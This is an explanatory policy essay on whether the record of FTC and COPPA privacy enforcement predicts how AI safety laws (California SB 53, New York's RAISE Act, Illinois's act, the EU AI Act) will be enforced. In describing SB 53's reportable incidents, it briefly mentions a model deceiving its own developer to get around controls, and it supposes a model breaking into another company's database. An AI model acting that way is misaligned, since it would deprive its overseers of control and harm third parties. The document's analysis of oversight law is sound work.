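# What consumer protection enforcement history predicts about enforcing AI safety commitments

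## What counts as an AI safety commitment, and who can enforce one?

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or monitor its AI models. These promises mostly concern rare, very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Such commitments became common in 2023. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that turn some of them into legal duties, with penalties for breach.

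It is hard to tell from the statutes alone how often anyone will pay those penalties. Consumer protection and privacy regulators in the United States and Europe have policed comparable promises about privacy and children's data since the late 1990s, and their record gives some idea of which duties officials act on. Enforcement depends a good deal on the legal form a promise takes.

### Pledges and company frameworks

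In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. No statute backed either pledge, and neither gave an official the power to penalise a signatory for ignoring it.

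A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The company writes the document and, until recently, could change it at any time. In the findings that open SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, California's legislators credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

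Even a voluntary framework has some legal weight, because it is a statement to the public and general consumer law forbids misleading statements. The newer statutes make the framework itself compulsory.

### Three state laws on one template

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

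A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the dangers of models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. For each new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is exempt.

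The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely up to the developer. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law sets no standards or methods for the company to adopt, but holds it to whatever it has written down. This rewards vagueness, since a developer that promises little is less likely to break a promise. It also makes the attorney general's job easier, because a case can rest on showing that the company didn't follow its own framework, without any ruling on what safe development requires.

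The duty to report incidents is narrow. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only four kinds of incident count. Two require that someone has died or suffered bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The last is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's database and hurt nobody might well fit none of these.

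Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The text has no rule for counting violations, so a court may have to decide whether ignoring a framework for a year is one violation or many. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still provide incident reports and basic model reports, but the penalty clause covers only those above it.

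Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists what legislators gave up to meet objections: independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was tougher still. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, its penalties were up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

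New York followed a similar path with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations, and banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban and copies most of California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

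The remaining differences look small but matter for enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by postponing a formal finding. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. The act also creates a specialised office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and is funded by the large developers. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, but the attorney general has to go to court over more serious violations.

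Illinois became the third state to follow this template when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) compares it with the other two laws and finds one large addition, an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. In the version that left the Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars auditors with a financial interest in the company. If the audits work, they will produce a written account every year of where a company departed from its own framework, which California's attorney general has to investigate to find. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit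 duties start only in 2028.

State legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so few large developers could avoid all three laws. The federal government could still displace them. SB 53 gives way by its own terms to any federal law that pre-empts it. As of July 2026 the federal government had not challenged the California or New York act, though Wilson Sonsini thought the audit requirement made the Illinois law more vulnerable to a challenge.

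### The European rules

The EU AI Act also covers models trained with less computation. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language. That is a thousandth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these requirements.

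These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A late amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the date for fines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to 2 December 2027.

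The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises compliance. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, have the model withdrawn from the market. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office soon used the mildest of those powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

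| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; risk assessment and mitigation for systemic-risk models |
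| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | Without undue delay (systemic-risk models) |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; state office for filing failures | Attorney general; emergency management agency for filing failures | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
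| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to €300 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

### Enforcers and legal terms

Older and more general laws apply alongside these statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has extended this power case by case, but the penalties for a first offence are still limited. Each state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces a similar state law. In Europe, national data protection authorities enforce privacy law and can act when a developer mishandles personal data.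 They do not supervise the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, but their decisions are the nearest European precedent for the work the AI Office is now starting.

Under US consumer law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Conduct is unfair, even without a false statement, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

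The ordinary law of deception is awkward to apply to AI safety. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, and then releases one untested. The announcement would be false, but FTC lawyers would also have to argue that it mattered to ordinary users when they chose a chatbot, and the people most at risk may not be customers. SB 53 avoids this problem because its ban on false statements doesn't mention consumers. But it gives the developer a good-faith defence, which the ordinary law of deception does not.

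Most FTC cases end in a consent order, which is a binding settlement. The company accepts certain duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and can face penalties if it breaks them. A civil penalty is money paid to the state as punishment, unlike refunds, which go to customers. A company may pay less than the announced penalty, because authorities sometimes suspend part of it when the company cannot pay.

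### From investigation to changed conduct

Press reports use "enforcement" for anything from a letter to a billion-dollar fine, so this section separates four stages. In an investigation, an authority gathers information, often in secret and often with no further result. A charge is a formal allegation that a company broke a particular duty, such as a complaint in court or the preliminary findings that the Commission must send before it fines a provider. A sanction is a penalty or binding order. Changed conduct means that the company or its competitors behave differently afterwards, which a sanction does not guarantee.

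A duty is enforced when a public authority or court has imposed a sanction or binding order for breaching it. The AI Office's requests for information do not meet this test and belong to the first stage. So do the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November. A duty is symbolic when it exists on paper but known breaches bring no sanction or binding order over several years. Most AI safety duties are too new to be either. Critics have already alleged breaches of SB 53, but it has been in force for only eleven months, and so short a period without a sanction or binding order proves little.

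The word "known" matters in that definition because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records law and let developers redact what they publish to protect security or trade secrets. A lack of penalties could therefore mean that companies are complying or that no outsider has discovered their violations.

### Why start from older promises?

Because there are so few AI cases, a forecaster has to start with how often authorities punished similar breaches elsewhere, and then adjust. Privacy law is a good comparison because its design is so similar. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and has penalised those that depart from it. SB 53 applies the same publish-and-follow design to safety frameworks, and is in the same division of the state's Business and Professions Code. The 72-hour deadline also has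 precedents. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, and New York's Department of Financial Services has long set the same limit for cybersecurity incidents at the firms it regulates.

Many of the enforcers are also the same. The attorneys general who will decide whether to sue under the new acts already have to choose among privacy, fraud and antitrust cases because their staff is limited. In each of those fields, the company knows far more than the investigator. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and government checks their claims. Privacy regulators have worked under much the same bargain for 25 years.

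The comparison with privacy law is weakest on the harm involved and the number of companies covered. A privacy breach leaves identifiable people who can complain, but a skipped safety test may injure nobody for years, which is a reason to expect less enforcement of duties that depend on complaints. Privacy law also covers a vast number of companies, most of which no regulator will ever examine, while the new acts cover a small group of very prominent ones, so an attorney general will at least know which companies to check for violations.

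## How did broken promises become punishable under US consumer law?

When American websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, no general law required them to, and nobody knew whether companies had to keep to them. Companies wanted to reassure customers and persuade Congress that regulation was unnecessary. About 2% of websites had some form of privacy notice in 1998, and virtually all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001, according to Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 law review article on how these policies came to have legal force.

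Several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and passengers sued them for breach of contract, claiming that they had violated their own privacy policies. All of those suits failed, mainly because the passengers could not show that they had lost anything. One court doubted that a privacy policy was a contract and noted that the plaintiffs did not claim to have read it. A customer who sued an AI developer for skipping a promised safety test would probably face the same difficulties.

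Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC could enforce this ban without a contract or a customer who had lost money, and had used it against false advertising for decades. In the late 1990s, the agency began to treat privacy policies as claims to customers that also had to be true.

### GeoCities

The first internet privacy case concerned GeoCities, a site that hosted personal home pages for more than 2 million members. Its membership form included optional questions on topics such as income and education. In August 1998, the FTC alleged that GeoCities had promised not to release the optional answers without permission, and to use the rest only for offers that members had requested, but that outside marketers received the information and used it for other solicitations. The FTC also alleged that GeoCities claimed to run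 a children's club that was actually run by outsiders, who kept the children's details.

GeoCities settled without admitting a violation and paid no penalty. The FTC's final order, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), prohibited the company from misrepresenting why it collected personal information. GeoCities also had to post a prominent privacy notice, let existing members have their data deleted, and obtain parental consent before collecting information from children 12 and under. No federal law in force at the time required that consent, although the industry's own guidelines recommended it. The FTC had accused GeoCities of making misleading statements, but the order also imposed duties the company had never promised to perform, and each later violation could cost it $11,000.

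### What the FTC has to prove

The legal test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. It counts a claim as material if the claim is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The test does not consider intent, so a company that meant to keep its promise but failed through carelessness is as liable as one that lied. The FTC also does not have to find anyone who believed the statement, because the test is whether it was likely to mislead. The agency looks at the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline.

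### How a case proceeds

Most cases start with a complaint from a consumer, a press report or a company's own disclosure, because the FTC has few staff to look for violations. Solove and Hartzog counted 46 staff in its privacy division. If the staff take up a case, they investigate in private. Their main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, testimony and written answers. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

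FTC staff who find a violation draft a complaint and a proposed order. The public seldom sees these drafts, but GeoCities had to mention the draft complaint against it in a securities filing, as InternetNews' *GeoCities Settles with FTC on Kids’ Data Complaint* reported. The commissioners may issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. The company can then contest it before an administrative law judge or sign a consent agreement. According to the FTC's (2025) guide to its powers, a consent agreement normally goes out for 30 days of public comment before the commissioners decide whether to make it final.

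The company then keeps records, sends in compliance reports, and, in many privacy and security cases, pays an outside professional to assess it every two years. Of 154 privacy orders that Solove and Hartzog examined, 86 had twenty-year terms.

Nearly every company settles, since it can avoid an expensive trial without admitting anything and usually without paying anything. The FTC also chooses its cases carefully. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close data security case to the commissioners. If staff apply the same caution to AI, they are unlikely to start with an untested theory about a safety pledge.

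### From broken promises to general standards

By early 2014 the FTC had brought just over 170 privacy complaints, and only one had produced a judicial opinion. Solove and Hartzog nevertheless argue that the settlements work like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes each complaint and order together. Privacy lawyers read them closely and advise clients to avoid the practices the FTC has challenged. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, said that internal memoranda routinely cited earlier settlements as precedent, and that the intended audience for an order was every company in a similar position.

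On this account, the rules also expanded to cover much more than broken promises. The early cases were about plain falsehoods. Liberty Financial allegedly told website visitors that their questionnaire answers would be anonymous, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Beware the FTC Is Monitoring Your Online Privacy Notices Policies*. Later complaints covered inadequate notice and poor data security. The FTC also began to use its unfairness power, which does not depend on a promise, against companies that changed their policies retroactively or chose harmful default settings. The file-sharing company Frostwire, for example, had to stop making users' downloaded files public by default without adequate notice. The orders also became more detailed, and some required a written security programme with risk assessments and staff training.

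There are good arguments against calling these settlements law. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and a company may sign to avoid publicity even if it could have won. Michael Scott, a critic whom Solove and Hartzog quote, thought the FTC's data security cases were "seemingly filed at random". In GeoCities, Commissioner Orson Swindle wrote separately to stress that the order did not mean other commercial websites were breaking the law. Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how lawyers and companies behave, but this does not show that a judge would accept the resulting rules. In 2014, two companies, Wyndham and LabMD, were still waiting for an answer on that question.

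### Four limits on the power

**Penalties.** A company that violates Section 5 for the first time normally pays no civil penalty. The FTC can seek one if the company has broken an existing order, a formal FTC rule or a statute with its own penalties, such as the children's privacy law COPPA. Formal rules take so much work that, by one count in 2010, the agency had not started one under its general procedure for 32 years. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had found the same practice unlawful in a case against someone else. But that finding must come from a litigated case, and the FTC has few such findings on privacy because it settles nearly all of its privacy cases. The settlements that Solove and Hartzog describe as a common law therefore don't expose other companies to these penalties.

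**Refunds.** For decades the FTC got around part of this problem by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the act, which allows injunctions, and asking the judge to order repayment as well. In a 2021 case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the power to seek injunctions did not include the power to recover money, and reversed an award of $1.27 billion (Justia, *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2021).

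The FTC can still get money for a first violation of Section 5, but only by winning two cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must first complete an administrative case and obtain a final order, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". So the FTC can prove deception without showing bad faith, but it must show something close to bad faith to get money. A developer that skipped a promised test through disorganisation might well be found to have deceived consumers but not have to pay.

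Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and ran up $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to the law firm Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 for deception and unfairness. Wyndham argued that the agency had no authority over data security and had never told companies what it expected of them. In August 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments, which meant the FTC could treat poor security as unfair without first writing rules about it.

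The law firm Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part II* (2015) points out that the judges used the overstated security claims in Wyndham's privacy policy as a reason to let the unfairness claim go ahead, even though the deception claim was not before them. A broken safety promise could likewise strengthen an unfairness case against an AI developer. The FTC would still have to show that the conduct caused substantial injury or was likely to, which is hard if the untested model has hurt nobody.

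The FTC's victory over Wyndham was also narrow. *In Wyndham, the FTC won a battle*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2015), excerpts an analysis by the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz. He noted that the court found only that Wyndham had fair notice of the statute itself, and that the question of notice would have to be reopened if the trial judge wanted to apply the more detailed standards the FTC had been developing. On that reading, the court did not endorse the law that the FTC had made through settlements.

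In 2016 the FTC issued a vague order requiring LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The case began after someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, exposing a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company found the file and offered LabMD its services. LabMD declined, and in 2009 the security company arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The agency filed a complaint in 2013.

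LabMD appealed, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's negligence was unfair, but found that the order did not tell LabMD to stop doing any particular thing. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), an advocacy group, explained that the FTC needs clear and convincing evidence to punish a violation of an order, and that the court thought the FTC could never prove to that standard that a practice was not "reasonable". The law firm Debevoise warned in *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording. The decision is binding only in the Eleventh Circuit, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company could choose the Eleventh.

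An order telling an AI developer to maintain "reasonable safeguards against catastrophic misuse" would have the same defect. Judge Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order, aimed at stopping employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have survived. By the same logic, the FTC could order a developer to run the tests listed in its own safety framework before each release and to publish the results. It could not draw such specific terms from a framework that promises only "appropriate" testing.

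### Can the FTC enforce the White House commitments?

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* disputed many commentators' complaint that nobody could enforce the White House commitments of July 2023. Senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed published principles, and at least some of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. If a company failed to do what it had said, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it had when companies falsely claimed to comply with voluntary agreements on transferring European data. State authorities had virtually identical powers. Kelley Drye conceded that much of the wording was vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, but thought the agency would probably find ways to enforce the pledges.

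The argument is sound, but only some of the commitments are specific enough for it to work. Kelley Drye picked out two that were, the promises on testing and on public reporting. A company that released a model with no outside testing would plainly break the testing promise, but it is much less clear that a company that tested badly would. Promises to "prioritise" research are even harder to enforce, because almost any amount of research could count.

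It is also doubtful that the companies were speaking to consumers, since they made the pledges at the White House and their obvious audience was the government. The FTC would answer that a promise can reach consumers through a blog post or a public event as well as an advertisement. It can also judge a statement by its effect on the particular group it was aimed at, even a well-informed one, so businesses that buy access to a model could be the relevant consumers. The European data cases are a weaker precedent here than they first appear, because companies that joined the first of those schemes agreed to submit to FTC enforcement if they broke the scheme's principles, and the White House signatories did not.

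The FTC presumes that express claims are *material*, and it generally presumes the same of claims about safety. The first presumption rests on the idea that a business would not advertise something unless it thought customers cared. That reasoning fits a claim on a product page better than a pledge that a company gave to head off regulation. It is also unclear whether the presumption about safety covers dangers to people other than the customer. Without a presumption, the FTC would need other evidence that the promise was material, such as a survey, or testimony from corporate buyers that they had asked about safety testing before signing a contract.

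The last defence is *puffery*, meaning exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. A slogan about caring deeply for humanity's future would probably count as puffery, but a statement that outside experts tested a model for biological risks before release would not, because it is either true or false.

The FTC would therefore have a much better case against a false statement in a model's launch announcement than against a broken White House pledge. The announcement is specific, accompanies a product, and describes something that has supposedly already happened. Even then, a first case would most likely end in an order not to make such false statements again, with no penalty.

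### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 encourages developers to make vague promises, and Section 5 on its own also encourages them to make none. Solove and Hartzog note that, in the early years, the FTC had nothing to enforce against a company that had no privacy policy and fell outside the specialised statutes. For AI, this would mean that developers who publish the most detailed safety plans face the greatest legal risk, while those who publish nothing face very little. The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive only where it makes something else misleading.

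Legislators can require companies to make promises. Congress did so in 1999, when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act made banks and other financial institutions give customers a privacy policy, and California's website privacy law and SB 53 work the same way. Such requirements address the problem of companies saying nothing, but only partly address the problem of companies being vague. Like SB 53, the privacy statutes mostly let companies decide what to promise. Companies could choose what data to collect and how to use it, provided they disclosed it.

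A legal requirement may also remove one reason to promise more than the minimum. Websites adopted privacy policies in the 1990s partly to show Congress that a law was unnecessary. An AI developer already subject to SB 53 has less to gain from trying to show that, though it may still want to impress its customers.

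## What has enforcement of children's privacy law achieved?

The FTC can rarely penalise a company for a first misleading statement, but it can penalise a first violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Congress passed COPPA in October 1998, two months after the FTC announced the GeoCities case, and it took effect in April 2000. The act imposes specific duties and has strong support from both parties. In March 2026 the Senate voted unanimously for a bill that would extend similar protections to everyone under 17, but it then stalled in the House, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Few AI safety laws are likely to have more political support, so COPPA is a good test of what a specific statute with penalties can achieve.

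### What the act requires, and of whom

A company subject to COPPA must post a privacy policy, notify parents directly and obtain "verifiable" parental consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The company might ask for a card payment, a signed form or a phone call, but a ticked box is not enough. It must also keep the information secure and delete it when no longer needed. Parents can ask to see the information or have it deleted.

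Since 2013, personal information has included persistent identifiers, such as a phone's serial number, if they can be used to recognise a user over time and across services. Companies may use these identifiers without consent for "internal operations", which include fixing faults and showing advertisements that match the content on the screen, but not to build a profile of a child for targeted advertising.

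The duties apply to two groups of companies. The first is companies whose services are "directed to children", which normally have to treat every user as a child. The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children from evidence such as its subject matter and use of cartoon characters. Recent amendments to the FTC's COPPA rule added marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services to that evidence, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026).

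Other services have duties only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child. The FTC alleged that the game developer Cognosphere took no corrective action even after learning that specific users were children. The actual-knowledge test gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents runs from discovery, which creates a similar incentive.

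### Eleven cases in five years

In 2022 Congress asked the FTC how many people worked on COPPA and what they had achieved. The FTC's response, the *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies*, states that no unit worked only on COPPA and that the work took up the equivalent of 9 to 11 full-time staff. That figure includes people who were revising the rule, answering questions from the public or checking whether companies could afford their penalties.

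Between May 2017 and May 2022 the FTC had 80 formal investigations open, meaning staff had decided to seek a civil investigative demand. It announced 11 cases, all of which ended in settlements, and sent warning letters to three more companies. Ten of the cases alleged violations of the COPPA rule, and the other concerned Miniclip, a games company that had falsely claimed to belong to an approved certification programme.

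Many of the 80 investigations were still active when the period ended, so the figures don't show that 69 failed. They are more useful as a measure of the FTC's capacity, which was roughly two finished cases a year with about ten staff.

The announced penalties overstate what most of these companies had to pay:

| Company | Year | Announced penalty | Amount payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurbo and WW (weight-loss app) | 2022 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
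| OpenX (advertising exchange) | 2021 | $7.5 million | $2 million |
| Recolor (colouring app) | 2021 | $3 million | $100,000 |
| HyperBeard (mobile games) | 2020 | $4 million | $150,000 |
| Google and YouTube | 2019 | $170 million | $170 million |
| Musical.ly (now TikTok) | 2019 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| i-Dressup (dress-up games) | 2019 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Retina-X (phone-monitoring apps) | 2019 | None | None |
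| VTech (electronic toys) | 2018 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Explore Talent (talent website) | 2018 | $500,000 | $235,000 |

YouTube accounts for 94% of the money payable under the ten settlements. In the other nine, the announced penalties totaled $22.9 million, but the companies were required to pay $10.4 million, or 45%. The FTC told Congress that it had obtained a penalty of at least $1.5 million in six of the ten cases, but only four of those six companies had to pay that much.

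The FTC can still collect a suspended penalty if the company lied about its finances. Inability to pay should matter less for AI safety laws, since large frontier developers can easily afford SB 53's penalties.

The longer record is similar. Angela Campbell, a Georgetown law professor who represented children's advocacy groups, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 July 2019 that the FTC had brought only 29 COPPA actions since 2000, or about 1.5 a year, and had settled every one (Campbell, 2019, *Testimony of Professor Angela J. Campbell*). She said the penalties had ranged from $10,000 to the $5.7 million that Musical.ly paid. The largest penalty was less than 0.01% of the value of Musical.ly's parent company, ByteDance, which was then worth about $75 billion.

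Campbell had also filed 14 requests for investigations since 2012, and the FTC had not publicly acted on any of them. The agency has no formal process for handling complaints from parents and does not say whether it is investigating a company.

### How common are violations?

A low case count could simply mean that companies obey the law, but for COPPA outside researchers have measured compliance directly.

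*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps from the children's programme of Google's app store. The apps' developers had all agreed to comply with COPPA. Each app ran for ten minutes on a phone with a modified version of Android, which recorded the data the app read and where it sent them, while a program tapped and swiped at random. Random taps cannot give verifiable parental consent, so any personal data that left the phone was sent without it.

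In the study, 73% of the apps sent sensitive data over the internet, and 40% did so at least once without standard encryption. About 19% sent identifiers to advertising or analytics companies whose terms banned the use of their software in children's apps, and 4.4% collected a child's location or enough data to infer it. The developer Tiny Lab shared GPS coordinates with advertisers in 81 of its 82 tested apps.

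Reyes and colleagues concluded only that a majority of the apps were potentially in violation, because they could not see what the recipients did with the identifiers, and some uses may have counted as permitted internal operations. But the test probably also missed violations, since in a trial on 401 apps, random tapping failed to reach 39% of the screens that a human tester found.

A majority of the 5,855 apps is at least 2,928, all from one programme in one app store. By comparison, the FTC brought ten cases under the rule in five years, against companies of every kind.

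Most of the problems came from software development kits, ready-made components that developers add to apps to show advertisements or analyse use. Facebook's kit, for example, had a setting to indicate that an app was for children. Of the 1,280 apps that used the kit, 92% either set this to "false" or never sent the setting. Serge Egelman, one of the researchers, later wrote that developers are often unaware of what data the kits collect (Egelman, in *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA*).

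*SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, also found that studies of mobile apps had consistently reported many COPPA violations, and suggested that some might be due to barriers to compliance rather than malice. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites a study of Android parental control apps, which found that 34% of them transmitted personal data without getting proper consent first, and that 72% did not disclose in their privacy policies that they passed data to other companies. These studies used different samples and methods from the 2018 test, so they do not show whether compliance has improved since the FTC began imposing much larger penalties.

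### The move to large companies

In April 2018, Campbell's clients had asked the FTC to investigate YouTube. Google said it did not need parental consent because YouTube was only for people aged 13 and over, although channels of nursery rhymes and toy reviews were among the most popular on the site. In September 2019, two months after Campbell's testimony, the FTC and New York's attorney general announced the $170 million settlement, which was about 30 times the previous record.

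Other large companies later settled cases too. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $275 million in a case about collecting children's data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million for keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, and Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million over the data it collected when children signed up for Xbox accounts. Campbell had complained in 2019 about Amazon's retention of children's recordings, and the FTC acted on the problem four years later.

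The YouTube settlement also made a later case possible. It required Google to build a system for channel owners to label videos as made for children, and to stop targeted advertising on the videos they labelled. The government later alleged that Disney had failed to label some of its videos, which allowed advertisers to target the children watching them. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the government also alleged that YouTube had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos and told Disney about it in mid-2020, but that Disney had not changed its policy.

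Disney settled in September 2025, five years after that warning. A court approved the order that December, imposing a $10 million penalty and requiring Disney to set up a compliance programme for its YouTube videos (Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction*). Disney had revenue of about $91 billion in its 2024 financial year, so the penalty equalled roughly an hour's revenue.

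The FTC has also continued to pursue smaller companies. Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million in January 2025. Apitor, which makes robot toys, settled that September over an app that let a Chinese company collect children's locations. Its $500,000 penalty was suspended in full, so it will pay nothing if it told the truth about its finances, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *It's all about the kids*. The order also did not require an independent auditor, which the FTC had often required in earlier settlements (Alston & Bird, 2025). The same month, the FTC filed a complaint against Iconic Hearts, which operates the anonymous messaging app Sendit, and against its chief executive.

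Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's Privacy Actions* (2026) notes that the FTC's five children's privacy actions from this period each involved a different kind of service, from toys to companion chatbots. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay up to $400 million in a repeat case, the largest settlement so far (Justice Department, 2026).

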